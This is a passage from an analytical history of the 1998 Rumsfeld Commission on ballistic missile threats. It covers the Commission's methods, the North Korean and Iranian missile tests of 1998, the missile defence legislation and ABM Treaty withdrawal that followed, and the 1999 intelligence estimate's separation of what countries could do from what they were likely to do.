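Intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments, so a specialist on Iranian missiles may not see what a colleague knows about North Korean ones. Graham told the Senate Armed Services Committee in September 1998 that perhaps only Tenet and one or two other senior officials had seen as much on the subject as the Commission. Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, later told the American documentary series FRONTLINE that some briefers gave totally different answers once the members told them what other specialists knew. Gingrich was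 not on the Commission, so his account is second-hand, but Garwin, who was a member, was impressed by how much North Korea was working with Iran and Pakistan.

The intelligence agencies already held everything the Commission saw, but few of their analysts could see all of it. The Commission also had three more years of observation than the drafters of the 1995 estimate. Some of the disagreement may therefore have had little to do with method.

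The agenda in the Commission's *Executive Summary of the Report* (1998) shows that the members also heard from people who had reached other conclusions, including David Osias, who had overseen the 1995 drafting, and Sidney Drell of the Gates panel. In April they held two sessions on the technical hurdles to long-range missiles and ways around them. They began drafting on 19 May and delivered a classified 307-page report to Congress on 15 July, along with a short public summary.

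### Working back from the first flight

According to the Commission's *Executive Summary*, the members set themselves three questions:

- What do we know about a country's missile industry, its efforts to get foreign help, and the scale and pace of its programmes?
- What do we not know about each of those?
- Could a country intent on threatening the United States get the technology by purchase, smuggling or spying, and then run its programme so as to leave as little time as possible between American discovery and a usable missile?

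The third question is how well a determined and secretive government could do. The answer is a judgment about what is possible, however much evidence goes into it, because the government's intention is a premise of the question.

The members then looked at each country in three ways. They examined its deployed forces, their command arrangements, the available warheads and the industry behind them. They compared the North Korean, Iranian, Iraqi and Pakistani programmes to see how far each had helped the others past difficult stages and how fast a determined country could move. They also examined the resources going into a programme, which they called inputs and which can become visible years before a flight test. These included the foreign technology a government was seeking, how urgently it was building facilities above and below ground, and how much extra cost and delay it would accept to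 hide them.

The Commission tried to measure how close a programme might be to the first flight of a long-range missile, whereas analysts usually measured how far it had come from a known starting point. Welch told the Armed Services Committee that the older method had worked for the Soviet Union because the Soviets' past work was a good guide to where they stood. North Korea was getting help from other countries, so the members took account of that help and asked what was left to do before a first flight.

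On the 1995 drafters' figures, an analyst who counts only what a poor country has built would forecast ten or more years of work, while one who asks what it still cannot get would forecast five at most, because the country could buy a guidance system abroad. The second method's weakness is that a country cannot easily buy the ability to make all the parts work together, and the Gates panel had warned that making them work together would take a long time. Blechman said at the Heritage Foundation that teams of engineers from rocket manufacturers had advised the Commission on the five-year figure.

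The members also pursued hypotheses that the agencies had not. Iran had reportedly acquired the RD-214, a Soviet rocket engine, or its designs. Graham said the Commission asked the agencies what kind of missile Iran could build with it. As he understood the reply, the agencies did not ask such questions until they saw Iran building one. The Commission then paid outside engineers to calculate how far missiles with variants of the engine could carry various payloads. The method worked best here because the engineers knew the engine's performance and did not have to guess Iran's intentions, though their calculations gave no reason to think that Iran would build the missile.

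### The No Dong and the Ghauri

The Commission's best example was the No Dong, a North Korean missile with an enlarged Scud engine and a range of 1,300 km. American and Soviet engineers had flown each new missile many times before their armed forces relied on it. The agencies therefore expected any country to run a regular series of tests before production, which would give them warning. As far as anyone knew, North Korea tested the No Dong once, in 1993, and then deployed it. Graham said the United States basically understood this about three years after the deployment.

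Pakistan tested the Ghauri, a version of the No Dong, in April 1998, while the Commission's members were still hearing briefings. They concluded that no known pattern of development could have predicted the launch. Pakistan had bought much of the progress that analysts expected it to make in stages. Welch called the underlying mistake mirror-imaging, the assumption that other countries will do things the way Americans did. The Gates panel had complained of the same mistake.

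The Commission concluded from these cases that the history of American and Soviet missile development had become "irrelevant". A government that wanted a few missiles to frighten its enemies did not need to meet American standards of accuracy, safety or reliability, so it could skip much of the work that had slowed earlier programmes. This was a strong argument against the 1995 estimate's assumption of five years of flight tests.

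The No Dong was weaker evidence about ICBMs. It has a single stage, and Thielmann objected that the Commission treated the step from such a missile to a multi-stage ICBM as quick and predictable, when even the most advanced countries had suffered serious setbacks in taking it. The Ghauri did not show that a country could do without tests, either. Garwin pointed out that North Korea could receive results from a Ghauri flight, so the No Dong may have had more testing than its own record suggests. When Senator Carl Levin asked whether a country would deploy a long-range missile untested, Garwin said he personally did not expect widespread deployment before a successful flight, which he thought "would be rash even for these countries."

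### Shorter routes to the same threat

The Commission considered several routes besides building an ICBM at home. A country could buy complete missiles, as Saudi Arabia had bought Chinese ones in 1988. It could put its missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Europe and the Soviet Union had tried to do in Cuba. It could test in another country, or use that country's test results. It could fire shorter-range missiles from a ship or an aircraft. The 1995 estimate had called such launches highly unlikely because they were so technically challenging, but Garwin wrote that the Commission "flatly disagreed".

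Some of these routes would have saved a country much more time than others. The Commission's example of foreign basing was Iran placing missiles in Libya, which Rumsfeld said would bring them about 1,500 km closer to the United States. If a missile launched from Iran needed a range of 10,000 km, one launched from Libya would still need about 8,500 km, and the Shahab-3, Iran's version of the No Dong, could fly only 1,300 km. A ship could cover the whole distance, so a missile that Iran or Iraq already had might be enough. The Commission thought Iraq could develop a ship-launched threat "in a very short time".

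It makes sense for a defender to consider several routes, because an enemy needs only one to work. An analyst who dismisses each route on its own as unlikely can miss how the small chances add up, as they did across countries in the 1995 forecast. But the Commission gave no probability for any route, so its readers could not work out the combined chance.

In August 1998, General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to a senator about the Commission's warning that a hostile country could get an ICBM quickly, by unconventional means and with foreign help, before U.S. intelligence agencies noticed. Shelton called this unlikely. Rumsfeld rejected that word, replying that countries had already sold whole missiles, fired them from ships and based them abroad.

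These precedents prove that each step is possible, but Shelton was judging whether a particular kind of government would combine them. A plan that depends on three independent steps, each with an even chance of success, has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding. Levin had pressed this point at the hearing. Rumsfeld replied that the answer to almost every piece of the question was yes, but that he could not recall whether the Commission had ever considered the pieces together.

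Garwin wrote that a country that seriously wanted to harm the United States could do so far more cheaply by bringing a nuclear weapon into a harbour aboard a ship. The Commission's remit also meant that its members had not assessed how missiles ranked against such dangers, a comparison that might have mattered to readers.

### The findings

The Commission's central finding was that North Korea and Iran could each "inflict major destruction on the U.S." about five years after deciding to acquire the means, and that Iraq could do so after ten. For several of those years, the United States might not know that a country had made the decision.

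The members added that the threat was "broader, more mature and evolving more rapidly" than the agencies had reported, and that the agencies were becoming less able to give timely and accurate estimates. Warning times were shrinking, and under some plausible scenarios, such as a ship launch, the sale of a working missile or a test in another country, the United States might have little or no warning before deployment. The members recommended only that the government review every policy that relied on long warning and revise it where appropriate.

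The five years ran from a country's decision to build an ICBM, not from July 1998, and would never begin if it never decided to. Graham told the Armed Services Committee that the United States could be on a five-year clock without knowing when it had started. If North Korea had decided four years earlier, it might have an ICBM within a year.

The summary is less clear about what would happen by the end of the five years. Its headline finding refers to major destruction, but elsewhere the milestone is the first flight of a long-range missile. A first flight shows that a rocket works, but destruction also requires a warhead that survives re-entry. The Commission judged that within five years Iran could demonstrate a missile of ICBM range "similar to the TD-2", North Korea's Taepo Dong 2. The basic Taepo Dong 2 could reach Alaska from North Korea but could not reach any part of the United States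 from Iran. The summary also describes an Iranian missile with a range of 10,000 km, which could hit targets north-east of a line from Philadelphia to St Paul, but gives no separate date for it.

On North Korea, the Commission and the 1995 estimate differed less than their main conclusions suggest. Both said the Taepo Dong 2 could reach parts of Alaska and the westernmost Hawaiian islands, and the 1995 estimate had said it might be operational between 2000 and 2005. The Commission thought lighter versions could fly 10,000 km and reach the western United States. It said these would need more time, without specifying how much, and probably another flight test. The 1995 estimate had mentioned that North Korea could have a missile of similar range by 2010 if it made unexpectedly fast progress.

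By the autumn of 1998, Rumsfeld and Blechman were saying that the estimate for Iraq should be five years, as it was for North Korea and Iran, rather than ten, because United Nations inspections were breaking down. Rumsfeld said the ten-year estimate was based on inspections and sanctions continuing. But in the summary, the ten years begin "once U.N.-imposed controls are lifted," and it explains that Iraq's plant was less developed than North Korea's or Iran's. The end of inspections would let Iraq start rebuilding its plant, but it is hard to see why that would halve the time needed.

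### Possibility, intention and near-certainty

The central finding concerns what a government could achieve if it decided to build missiles, and it would remain true even if no government ever did. In *What we did*, Garwin listed more conditions than the finding includes. The countries had to give their missile programmes high enough priority, fund them fully and make good use of foreign help. A bankrupt country might meet none of these conditions, so someone who read only the central finding would get a more alarming picture than Garwin's.

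In the summary, the members also made claims about intention. They wrote that North Korea and Iran each placed "a high priority on threatening U.S. territory" and were "even now pursuing" missiles for that purpose. This could be false even if the engineering judgment was right. Just before this, the members had allowed that the two programmes might for the moment be aimed mainly at regional enemies. They cited no evidence for the stronger claim in the public text, though the relevant evidence may have been secret.

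Anyone who accepts both claims will probably conclude that a country already pursuing an ICBM, and able to have one five years after deciding to build it, will probably have one by about 2003. The Commission never wrote this, but Thielmann argued that its language created a strong impression that the five-year periods for North Korea and Iran had already begun, and the passage does naturally read that way.

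In other sentences, the members claimed near-certainty. They wrote that foreign assistance "is a fact", that North Korea was highly likely to have produced considerable numbers of No Dongs, and that the ballistic missile threat was not distant. They also criticised "a narrow focus on the certain that obscures the almost-certain". In Sherman Kent's scheme, "almost certain" meant odds of about 93 percent. Foreign assistance and the production of No Dongs may well have deserved such confidence. But the members used the phrase to defend their whole method, including its estimates of what countries could achieve in future, which were much less certain than Russia's help to Iran.

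### Extrapolating beyond the evidence

The Commission acknowledged that its method required analysts to extrapolate beyond what the hard evidence clearly supported. Its main argument for the method was that when analysts had assessed important programmes only by what they knew, their assessments had lagged the true state of those programmes by "two to eight years", and they had missed some programmes completely.

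The public summary does not identify the programmes or give their number. The figure may have come from the "contemporaneous" histories of the Iranian and North Korean missile programmes listed in the agenda. The No Dong, with its delay of about three years, fits near the lower end.

Even if the figure is accurate, it covers only one kind of error. A lag is the time between a real development and its discovery, so a list of lags cannot include developments that analysts expected but that never happened. To know whether extrapolation improves forecasts, one would also have to count the false alarms it produces. Overestimates were not rare, since the agencies had overstated the pace of Soviet modernisation every year from 1974 to 1986. The lags also range from two to eight years, so correcting for them adds six years of uncertainty, which is longer than the Commission's five-year forecast.

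Rumsfeld and Graham also argued that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. That depends on how likely the analysts were to find something if it was there. Suppose they think there is an even chance that a country has started an ICBM programme, and that they would notice signs of one 60 percent of the time. If they see nothing, the chance should fall to about 29 percent:

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29

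If the country hides things so well that analysts would notice a programme only 10 percent of the time, finding no sign of one lowers the chance that it exists only to about 47 percent. Good concealment can therefore make finding nothing almost worthless as reassurance. But it can never raise the probability above its starting value, so finding nothing is never evidence that a programme exists.

By this standard, the Commission was right about decisions, designs and underground workshops, which are easy to hide. Flight tests are harder to hide. General Eugene Habiger, who commanded American strategic nuclear forces from 1996 to 1998, told FRONTLINE that satellites detect the heat of every missile launch and locate it almost at once. Garwin agreed that they would reveal a test of a multi-stage missile. Rumsfeld answered that a country could test on someone else's territory, where observers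 might not realise whose missile it was. That is possible, but satellites would still have detected the launch, giving analysts something to investigate.

The Commission also assumed that any country determined to have a long-range missile would do its best to hide its work and deceive observers. On its own, this assumption would have repeated Team B's mistake, because finding nothing would also have fit the theory. The Commission's attention to inputs partly guarded against this, because tunnels, purchases and visiting engineers are evidence analysts can check. Woolsey told Scarborough that the agencies had been unwilling to use judgment to fill gaps in the evidence. He had a point, since every forecast goes beyond its evidence, including the 1995 estimate.

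The remaining problem was that the members often did not distinguish in the public summary between what they knew, what they didn't know and what they thought. Rumsfeld liked a saying he attributed to Colin Powell, that analysts should report all three, and Welch added that they should make sure to distinguish them. Yet the members described an Iranian ICBM that nobody had seen in the same firm tone as the No Dong's deployment, which had happened.

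### What the members said afterwards

Nine days after the report came out, Spring (1998), in *The Rumsfeld Commision Corrects Faulty Assesment*, said that a Third World country could deploy a missile threat "in as little as five years". He did not mention that the commission counted the five years from a country's decision to acquire such missiles. The commission had also warned that the United States might not notice that decision for several years, but Spring wrote that officials would have no way of knowing about the threat until it had materialised. Republicans in Congress soon cited the report as a reason to deploy a missile defence.

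Garwin spent years correcting people for reading the Commission's report as a prediction. He told the Armed Services Committee in September 1998 that "we did not attach likelihood judgments" to the scenarios, though he added that the most likely outcome is not always the one that happens. In *What we did*, he called the differences from the 1995 estimate "more apparent than real", since the Commission had never predicted that the missiles would appear. He still thought the estimate's drafters had been wrong on some points, especially in expecting signs of a new ICBM programme many years before deployment. In *Count on Rumsfeld, Not the Missile Shield* (2000), he repeated that a threat from North Korea or Iran could emerge within five years, "not that it would emerge". He also praised Rumsfeld, who was about to become defence secretary again, for his energy and fairness.

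Garwin mostly blamed the press for the belief that the Commission had endorsed missile defence, and he eventually got the *New York Times* to print a correction. He said that Gingrich had promised not to claim such an endorsement and had kept his word. Gingrich had little need to claim one, because by his account to FRONTLINE, the report had moved the debate from whether there was a threat to what to do about it.

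Blechman stayed closer to the report's original tone. At the Heritage Foundation, he was careful to say that the five years ran from a decision, not from the report's publication, but he thought events since July 1998 seemed to support the projection, particularly in North Korea.

Other members denied that they had taken a worst-case view. Rumsfeld said that anyone who thought so had not read the report, and he cited the members' experience, their 200 briefings and their unanimity. Wolfowitz gave FRONTLINE a similar answer. These are reasons to take the report seriously, but they do not show that the commission avoided a worst-case view. A careful and unanimous group can still describe how fast a programme would go if its government was determined, foreign suppliers were willing and nothing went badly wrong. The five-year figure was closer to a worst case than to a forecast of what would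 probably happen, although the report also included worse scenarios, such as the overnight purchase of a complete missile.

The main criticism from the physicists Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright was that the Commission had assessed which threats were possible and not which were likely. Wright had contributed a paper on North Korea to the Commission's working papers. When FRONTLINE put the objection to Garwin about four years after the report, he said the members had been quite precise in describing what could happen. He then conceded that perhaps they should have said it was "possible but not likely".

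Rumsfeld had firmly rejected Shelton's "unlikely", so he probably would not have signed a report that made the same judgment. The nine members may have agreed only because they left the odds out of the report.

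## The missile launches of 1998 and the decisions that followed

The Clinton administration prepared its reply before the Commission reported. In a briefing paper dated the evening of 14 July 1998, *Ballistic Missile Threat and U.S. Policy*, officials stood by the forecast that the intelligence agencies had sent to Congress in March. They wrote that countries other than Russia, China "and perhaps North Korea" were unlikely to deploy an ICBM able to reach any part of the United States before 2010. The agencies had therefore already made an exception for North Korea, whose later launch many people thought had settled the argument. In July, the agencies' main disagreement with the Commission was over Iran and Iraq.

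The paper also describes the administration's existing missile defence plan, known as "3+3". The Pentagon would develop and test a system by 2000, and if the president then decided to deploy it, it could be ready by 2003. Officials admitted that this schedule already carried very high risk. Republicans in Congress wanted a commitment to deploy. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Missile Defence Developments* (1998), Floyd Spence told his House committee the day after the report that the threat was "not 15 years away" but "here and now". The Commission had not described the threat from North Korean or Iranian ICBMs that way.

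### The Shahab-3

On 22 July, a week after the report, Iran tested the Shahab-3 for the first time. The missile exploded about 100 seconds after launch, according to the Arms Control Association, though Iran called the test a success. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Recent Missile Test* judged that Iranian engineers could probably check only the motor and the aerodynamics in flight, and possibly the guidance. A Pentagon spokesman quoted in Garamone's *Iranian Missile Test Deemed "Worrisome"* (1998) said that Iran would need several more tests before it could trust the missile.

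The Shahab-3 could threaten Israel, Saudi Arabia and American troops in the Gulf, but not the United States. Its North Korean design illustrated the trade in missile technology that the Commission had described. But Robert Walpole, the intelligence officer responsible for the agencies' missile estimates, pointed out that even with foreign help, Iran had tested its version several years after North Korea tested the original. In *North Korea's Taepo Dong Launch and Some Implications*, Walpole (1998) expected that Iran would need many years to develop a missile with a 10,000 km range if it kept to that pace, unless it bought one or copied a North Korean shortcut.

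### The Taepo Dong-1

On 31 August 1998, North Korea launched a rocket over Japan. American analysts had seen the preparations in satellite images up to two weeks earlier, early enough for the United States to send ships and aircraft to watch. The Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Launches Staged Rocket That Overflies Japanese Territory* describes a No Dong first stage and a Scud second stage, the combination that American analysts called the Taepo Dong-1. Officials at first took the launch for a missile test. On 4 September, North Korea announced that it had put a satellite into orbit and that the satellite was broadcasting patriotic hymns. Ten days later, the State Department said that North Korea had tried to orbit a very small satellite but failed.

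According to the Japan Defense Agency's *Response of the Defense Agency to the Missile Launch by North Korea*, the first stage separated one or two minutes after launch and fell into the Sea of Japan. A cover from the nose fell into the Pacific. Just before the second stage's engine stopped, a small object that apparently burned solid fuel broke away from the stage. This object flew only briefly and never reached the speed needed for orbit. The agency still thought the launch was probably a missile test, partly because it knew of no separate North Korean space programme. Whether it was a missile test or a satellite launch made little difference for judging what North Korean engineers could do, since either would have taught them how to separate and control stages.

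North Korea's engineers separated stages twice on their first attempt. This was progress, because U.S. intelligence agencies had listed staging among the obstacles to developing an ICBM from Scud technology.

The third stage was important because a small motor can add a great deal of speed to a light payload. Suppose that a third stage has 400 kg of propellant and 150 kg of casing, with a specific impulse of 2,600 newton-seconds per kilogram. By the rocket equation, it adds about 2.9 km per second to a 50 kg payload:

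2,600 × ln (600 ÷ 200) ≈ 2,860 metres per second

With a 300 kg payload, the same motor adds only about 1.7 km per second, and the heavier load also slows the two stages below. A rocket can therefore have intercontinental range with a payload too light to be a nuclear weapon. Walpole said that the two-stage Taepo Dong-1 could carry several hundred kilograms about 2,000 km. If North Korea fixed the third stage, the rocket could carry a small payload more than 5,500 km, though very inaccurately. A member of the Commission told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a small payload meant tens of kilograms, too little for most nuclear weapons but enough for a biological one. Thielmann said that critics called such a weapon the "golf ball of death", and added that germs would have trouble surviving the heat of re-entry.

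The rocket North Korea launched in 1998 carried no re-entry vehicle, so the flight gave no evidence that the country could build one. The first American satellite weighed only 14 kg, as Walpole noted, and the rocket that launched it was not an ICBM.

### What analysts had foreseen

For years the agencies had expected a two-stage Taepo Dong-1 test. Walpole said the stage separation came "roughly on the timetable we expected". The agencies had not expected a third stage or a satellite.

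The Commission had not expected the third stage either. Walpole said that outside experts looking at the same intelligence had also left it out of their projections, and Rumsfeld told the Senate Armed Services Committee in September that "none of us anticipated this type of flight." This reflects a little poorly on the Commission's method, because an exercise like its calculations for Iran's Soviet engine could have shown what a small extra motor would do for the Taepo Dong-1. Still, the members had warned that there would be surprises, a possibility the agencies had emphasized much less.

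The agencies had also overestimated North Korea's progress. Some analysts had predicted that the larger Taepo Dong 2 would fly by the end of 1998. In testimony printed as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *The National Intelligence Estimate on the Ballistic Missile Threat* (2000), Walpole said that they had underestimated what the Taepo Dong 1 could do, and that he wished he had been the analyst who thought of the third stage. He said they had also expected North Korea to start testing these rockets years earlier than it did.

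### The claims of vindication

Many in Congress thought the launch had proved the Commission right. Senator Robert Smith told its members that recent events had demonstrated their accuracy. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, called it an "absolute, irrefutable fact" that a hostile power would soon have missiles able to exterminate whole American cities. A House committee member said the launch had "confirmed" the warning. Armed Forces Journal's *Off the radar* later put the launch within a week of the report, but 47 days separated them. Iran had tested a missile within about a week of the report, but it blew up.

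The launch supported some of what the Commission had said. American analysts had missed an important feature of a programme they were watching closely. The launch also weakened the argument that a poor and isolated country would find staging too difficult. Rumsfeld made both points to the Senate.

The launch provided much less evidence about whether North Korea could have a nuclear-armed ICBM within five years of deciding to build one. Evidence favours one view over another only if it was more likely under that view, and the agencies had also predicted a Taepo Dong-1 test. Suppose someone gives the five-year claim an even chance, and thinks a launch like this one was 60 percent likely if the claim was true and 50 percent likely if it was false. After the launch, they should raise the claim's probability only to about 55 percent. The presence of a third stage and the clean separations might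 justify a larger increase, but the third stage failed, and the launch did not test a re-entry vehicle.

Walpole even thought the launch counted against the Commission's five-year figure. He believed North Korea had decided to acquire an ICBM at least ten years earlier, and it had only now conducted a flight test. If he was right about the decision, the programme had taken at least twice as long as the Commission said it might and still had not produced a deployed missile.

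When a senator asked whether the launch had changed the five-year estimate, Rumsfeld said no, because the five years started from a decision and nobody outside North Korea knew when it was made. But without that date, a launch in 1998 could neither confirm nor refute the estimate.

Rumsfeld also told the committee that the likelihood of a successful Taepo Dong 2 test had "gone up considerably". This was a reasonable inference from two successful stage separations, but the Commission had avoided making likelihood judgments in July. Graham went further, saying that North Korea was potentially one Taepo Dong 2 test away from a missile that could carry a nuclear weapon to essentially any American city. Robert Bell, a national security aide to Clinton, thought the step from the Taepo Dong 1 to the Taepo Dong 2 was "really quite profound" and still expected at least three years' warning of an ICBM.

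### General Shelton's objections

General Shelton had sent his criticism of the Commission to Senator James Inhofe on 24 August, a week before North Korea launched the Taepo Dong-1. He called the Commission's scenario unlikely, but he also wrote that North Korea was moving closer to testing that missile and that the military had taken this into account.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies* (1999) prints more of the letter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were confident that the agencies could warn of a hostile state's "indigenous development and deployment" of an ICBM. They thought such states currently threatened the United States with weapons of mass destruction delivered by terrorist methods. They believed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty still served the national interest and was not holding back the missile defence programme. Shelton added that the country had to deal with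 all its threats according to "a balanced judgment of risks and resources."

Rumsfeld attacked Shelton's use of the word "indigenous". He agreed that the agencies could probably track a purely home-grown missile programme, but said there was no such thing, since all these countries helped one another. This was a fair criticism of the wording, but it does not show that the agencies would miss a programme that had foreign help. They had followed North Korea's programme since the early 1990s.

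Graham had a better reply to Shelton, who thought it unlikely that a country would acquire an ICBM with less than about three years' warning. Graham said this had already happened with a medium-range missile, the No Dong. The precedent shows that warning could fail in this way, and perhaps that Shelton was too confident. But the No Dong is a single-stage missile, and the agencies' record on it is a poor guide to how often they would miss an ICBM.

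Rumsfeld acknowledged to the Foreign Relations Committee that the Pentagon had to consider budgets and other threats, but said that if this was its reason, it should say so. Shelton had more or less said so in his remark about risks and resources. That remark raised the question of how much the country should spend on this danger when it faced others. The Commission had not examined that question, and the answer depends partly on how likely an early ICBM is, as well as on whether one is possible.

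### The National Missile Defense Act

The Commission's report and the launches did not change the result of the Senate's votes on missile defence. In May 1998, supporters of Senator Thad Cochran's bill to commit the country to a national missile defence fell one vote short of the 60 they needed to bring it to the floor. The Arms Control Association reports that the Commission and the two launches encouraged Republicans to try again, but on 9 September they again won 59 votes, with 41 against. Government Executive's *Senate votes down missile defense plan* (1998) notes that the same four Democrats joined all 55 Republicans. However, the government did not publicly confirm the satellite attempt until five days after the second vote.

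The administration acted first, in January 1999, when Defense Secretary William Cohen, with Shelton beside him, said the missile threat was real and growing. *Secretary Cohen's Missile Defense Proposal* (Holmes, 1999) put the cost of the new plan at $10.5 billion over six years, an increase of $6.6 billion. The administration had not yet decided to deploy a defense, and it moved the earliest deployment date from 2003 to 2005.

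On 17 March 1999 the Senate passed a new version of Cochran's bill by 97 to 3. CBS News' *Senate Approves Missile Defense* attributes the Democrats' change of position to North Korean missile tests and to revelations of Chinese weapons espionage, which had nothing to do with the Commission. The bill had also changed. One amendment made any deployment subject to the normal authorisation and funding process, and another supported further negotiated cuts in nuclear arms. Clinton (1999) said in *Statement on National Missile Defense Legislation* that the first amendment made clear that nobody had yet decided to deploy, and he dropped his veto threat. The House approved the Senate's amendment by 345 to 71, according to Voteview's *106th Congress > House > Vote 143* (1999).

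Clinton signed the *National Missile Defense Act of 1999* on 22 July, a year after the Shahab-3 test. The act made it U.S. policy to deploy an effective national missile defence "as soon as is technologically possible". Some Republicans said this obliged the government to build one. The day after signing it, Clinton said he would decide in 2000, and the Arms Control Association lists his four criteria as the technology, the threat, the cost and the effect on arms control. The Commission had addressed only the threat. Democrats who still opposed early deployment could vote for the law because it left the other three questions open.

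### Clinton's deferral and the end of the treaty

The Commission's influence is clearer in the Pentagon's schedule. At a briefing in about June 2000, published by the State Department's International Information Programs, the Pentagon official Jacques Gansler said it was "very clear" that the programme's dates came partly from the Rumsfeld Commission. He said planners would "anticipate seeing" missiles of ICBM range from North Korea, and possibly Iran, in about 2005. The planners had turned the Commission's conditional five-year estimate into a date by which they expected a threat. Gansler did not present the date as a precaution, although it can make sense to plan for an early threat without thinking it likely.

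In July 2000, Cohen (2000) made the case for a missile defence to the Senate in *US Defense Secretary NMD Testimony*. He relied on the agencies' 1999 estimate, which judged separately what countries could do and what they were likely to do. Clinton then left the decision on deployment to his successor, saying that he did not yet have enough confidence in the technology. According to the Nautilus Institute, the expected deployment date slipped again, to 2006.

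George W. Bush had promised a missile defence in his election campaign. In December 2001 he announced that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Thielmann complained that Bush withdrew before choosing a design that would have required withdrawal. The withdrawal also ended START II, a treaty that would have cut American and Russian strategic weapons by half. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the plan that followed was to have six interceptors in Alaska and four in California by the end of January 2005. Thielmann put the cost of pursuing strategic defences at tens of billions of dollars over five fiscal years.

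Thielmann holds the report and the North Korean launch largely responsible for all this, describing them as a political tidal wave that engulfed the treaty. They did make it harder to argue that the United States could wait to build a missile defence. But Republicans had wanted a national defence since at least 1995, and Clinton's 3+3 plan was under way before the Commission reported. North Korea would presumably have launched its rocket even without the Commission. Clinton's government was also already divided over the treaty. According to the Hoover Institution, Cohen said in January 1999 that the United States would leave the treaty if Russia refused to amend it, and the next day a White House aide called it "a cornerstone of strategic stability".

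The report probably did more to justify the withdrawal than to cause it. Bush wanted a missile defence that the treaty prohibited, and the unanimous report of a bipartisan commission gave him grounds to say the need was urgent. The report's influence is also hard to separate from that of the commission's members, because by 2001 Rumsfeld was Secretary of Defense and Wolfowitz was his deputy.

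## The 1999 estimate puts "could" beside "likely"

In September 1999 the intelligence agencies published a summary of the estimate that Cohen later used to argue for a missile defence. Congress had asked for an annual report on missile threats, and this was the first full NIE on the subject since 1995. For each country of concern, the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999) gave separate judgments of when the country could test an ICBM able to reach the United States and when it was likely to.

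Robert Walpole, who oversaw the estimate, brought in outsiders. Former members of the Rumsfeld Commission read drafts and looked for questions that the agencies had missed. Missile contractors designed rockets that a poor country might put together quickly. Specialists in politics and economics considered what could lead a government such as Russia's to sell an ICBM. This came close to the red team that the Gates panel had proposed in 1996, except that the agencies then judged how likely the scenarios were.

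### Walpole's three changes

Walpole explained the new approach to a Senate subcommittee on 9 February 2000, at a hearing printed as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *National Intelligence Estimate on the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (2000). He said the agencies now looked ahead to 2015 instead of 2010 and judged what countries could do separately from what they were likely to do. They also now counted a missile as a threat from its first successful flight test, instead of waiting for deployment.

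The threat could seem to have grown between the 1995 and 1999 estimates just because the second one ended later. Both covered about 15 years, so a missile that analysts expected in 2012 would fall outside the first period but inside the second. Someone who compared only the two headlines would see a new threat, even if analysts had already expected that missile in 1995.

Walpole thought the pairing of "could" and "likely" was probably the most important change. He said earlier intelligence reports had considered only what countries would most likely do, while the Commission had considered only what they could do. He believed "an honest thorough analysis was going to need both".

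He called the new milestone *initial threat availability*, a term the agencies had introduced in an October 1998 update. An older phrase, "emergency operational capability", made him think of fire trucks. He used "deployment" to mean that a country had fully integrated a missile into its armed forces and their doctrine. He argued that a country could threaten others without going that far. After one successful test, it could stand another missile on the same launch pad and aim it at the United States. He admitted that the missile would be easy to destroy there.

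This makes sense if the government mainly wants to frighten its enemies. The drafters judged that North Korea, Iran and Iraq would want ICBMs more for deterrence and "coercive diplomacy" than for fighting a war, and an unreliable missile can still deter. But the new milestone was vague, as Thielmann complained in 2003. He asked whether the test had to be fully successful, and whether a government would trust its missile after a single success. The drafters also defined the milestone as the first successful test but projected dates for the first test, whether or not it worked. The difference matters for launches like North Korea's in 1998, when the rocket flew but its third stage failed.

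### The two judgments for each country

In their main projection, the drafters sorted countries by how likely each was to threaten the United States with ICBMs by 2015. Russia, China and North Korea "most likely" would, Iran "probably" would, and Iraq "possibly" would. In the table, a light payload is big enough for a chemical or biological weapon, and a heavy payload is several hundred kilograms, enough for an early nuclear weapon.

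| Country | What it could do | What analysts thought likely |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Convert the Taepo Dong-1 into an inaccurate ICBM with a light payload; test the Taepo Dong-2, which could carry a heavy one, at any time | Most expected a Taepo Dong-2 test in 1999, probably as a space launch vehicle, unless politics delayed it; they thought a Taepo Dong-1 weapon unlikely |
| Iran | Test an ICBM with a light payload within a few years (most analysts), or with a heavy one between 2005 and 2010 with Russian help | Three views of a first ICBM test: likely before 2010 and very likely before 2015; at most an even chance by 2010 and better than even by 2015; less than even by 2015 |
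| Iraq | Test an ICBM with a light payload within a few years if it started at once (most analysts), or with a heavy one between 2005 and 2010, depending on foreign help | Most thought a test unlikely before 2015; some thought it likely by then, and possible before 2010 with foreign help |

Analysts agreed far more about what these countries could do than about what they would do. Walpole explained the three views on Iran to Senator Carl Levin. His own group took the date by which Iran could test an ICBM and added only a few years for problems, because North Korea's third stage had surprised them and some countries had deployed missiles after very few tests. Another group added more time, reasoning that "this is still rocket science". The remaining analysts thought Iran might also decide for political reasons not to build an ICBM. Walpole said that most analysts belonged to the first two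 groups, that neither was dominant, and that all three positions were defensible.

Walpole's group and the group that added more time both started from the "could" date, so any mistake in it carried over into their forecasts. They might have started instead from how long other countries had taken. The Gates panel had cited the slow Chinese and Indian programmes, which suggest a later date for Iran, although Russian and North Korean help might have let Iran move faster.

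Still, the forecasts for Iran improved on the 1995 estimate, which GAO had criticised for giving no odds. "Less than an even chance by 2015" is a rough figure that a reader can use and later check.

### What the 1995 estimate and the Commission had judged

Senator Fred Thompson said at the hearing that every major assessment seemed to bring the threat closer. Walpole replied that comparing the 1995 estimate with the Commission's report was "an apples and oranges thing", because the estimate gave only "likely" judgments and the report gave only "could" judgments. When Thompson asked whether the agencies had changed their standard, Walpole said they had "added a standard".

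He was mostly right about the Commission. Its members attached no likelihoods to their scenarios, but they also wrote that North Korea and Iran were already pursuing missiles to threaten American territory. That claim went beyond what the two governments could do to what they were doing and why.

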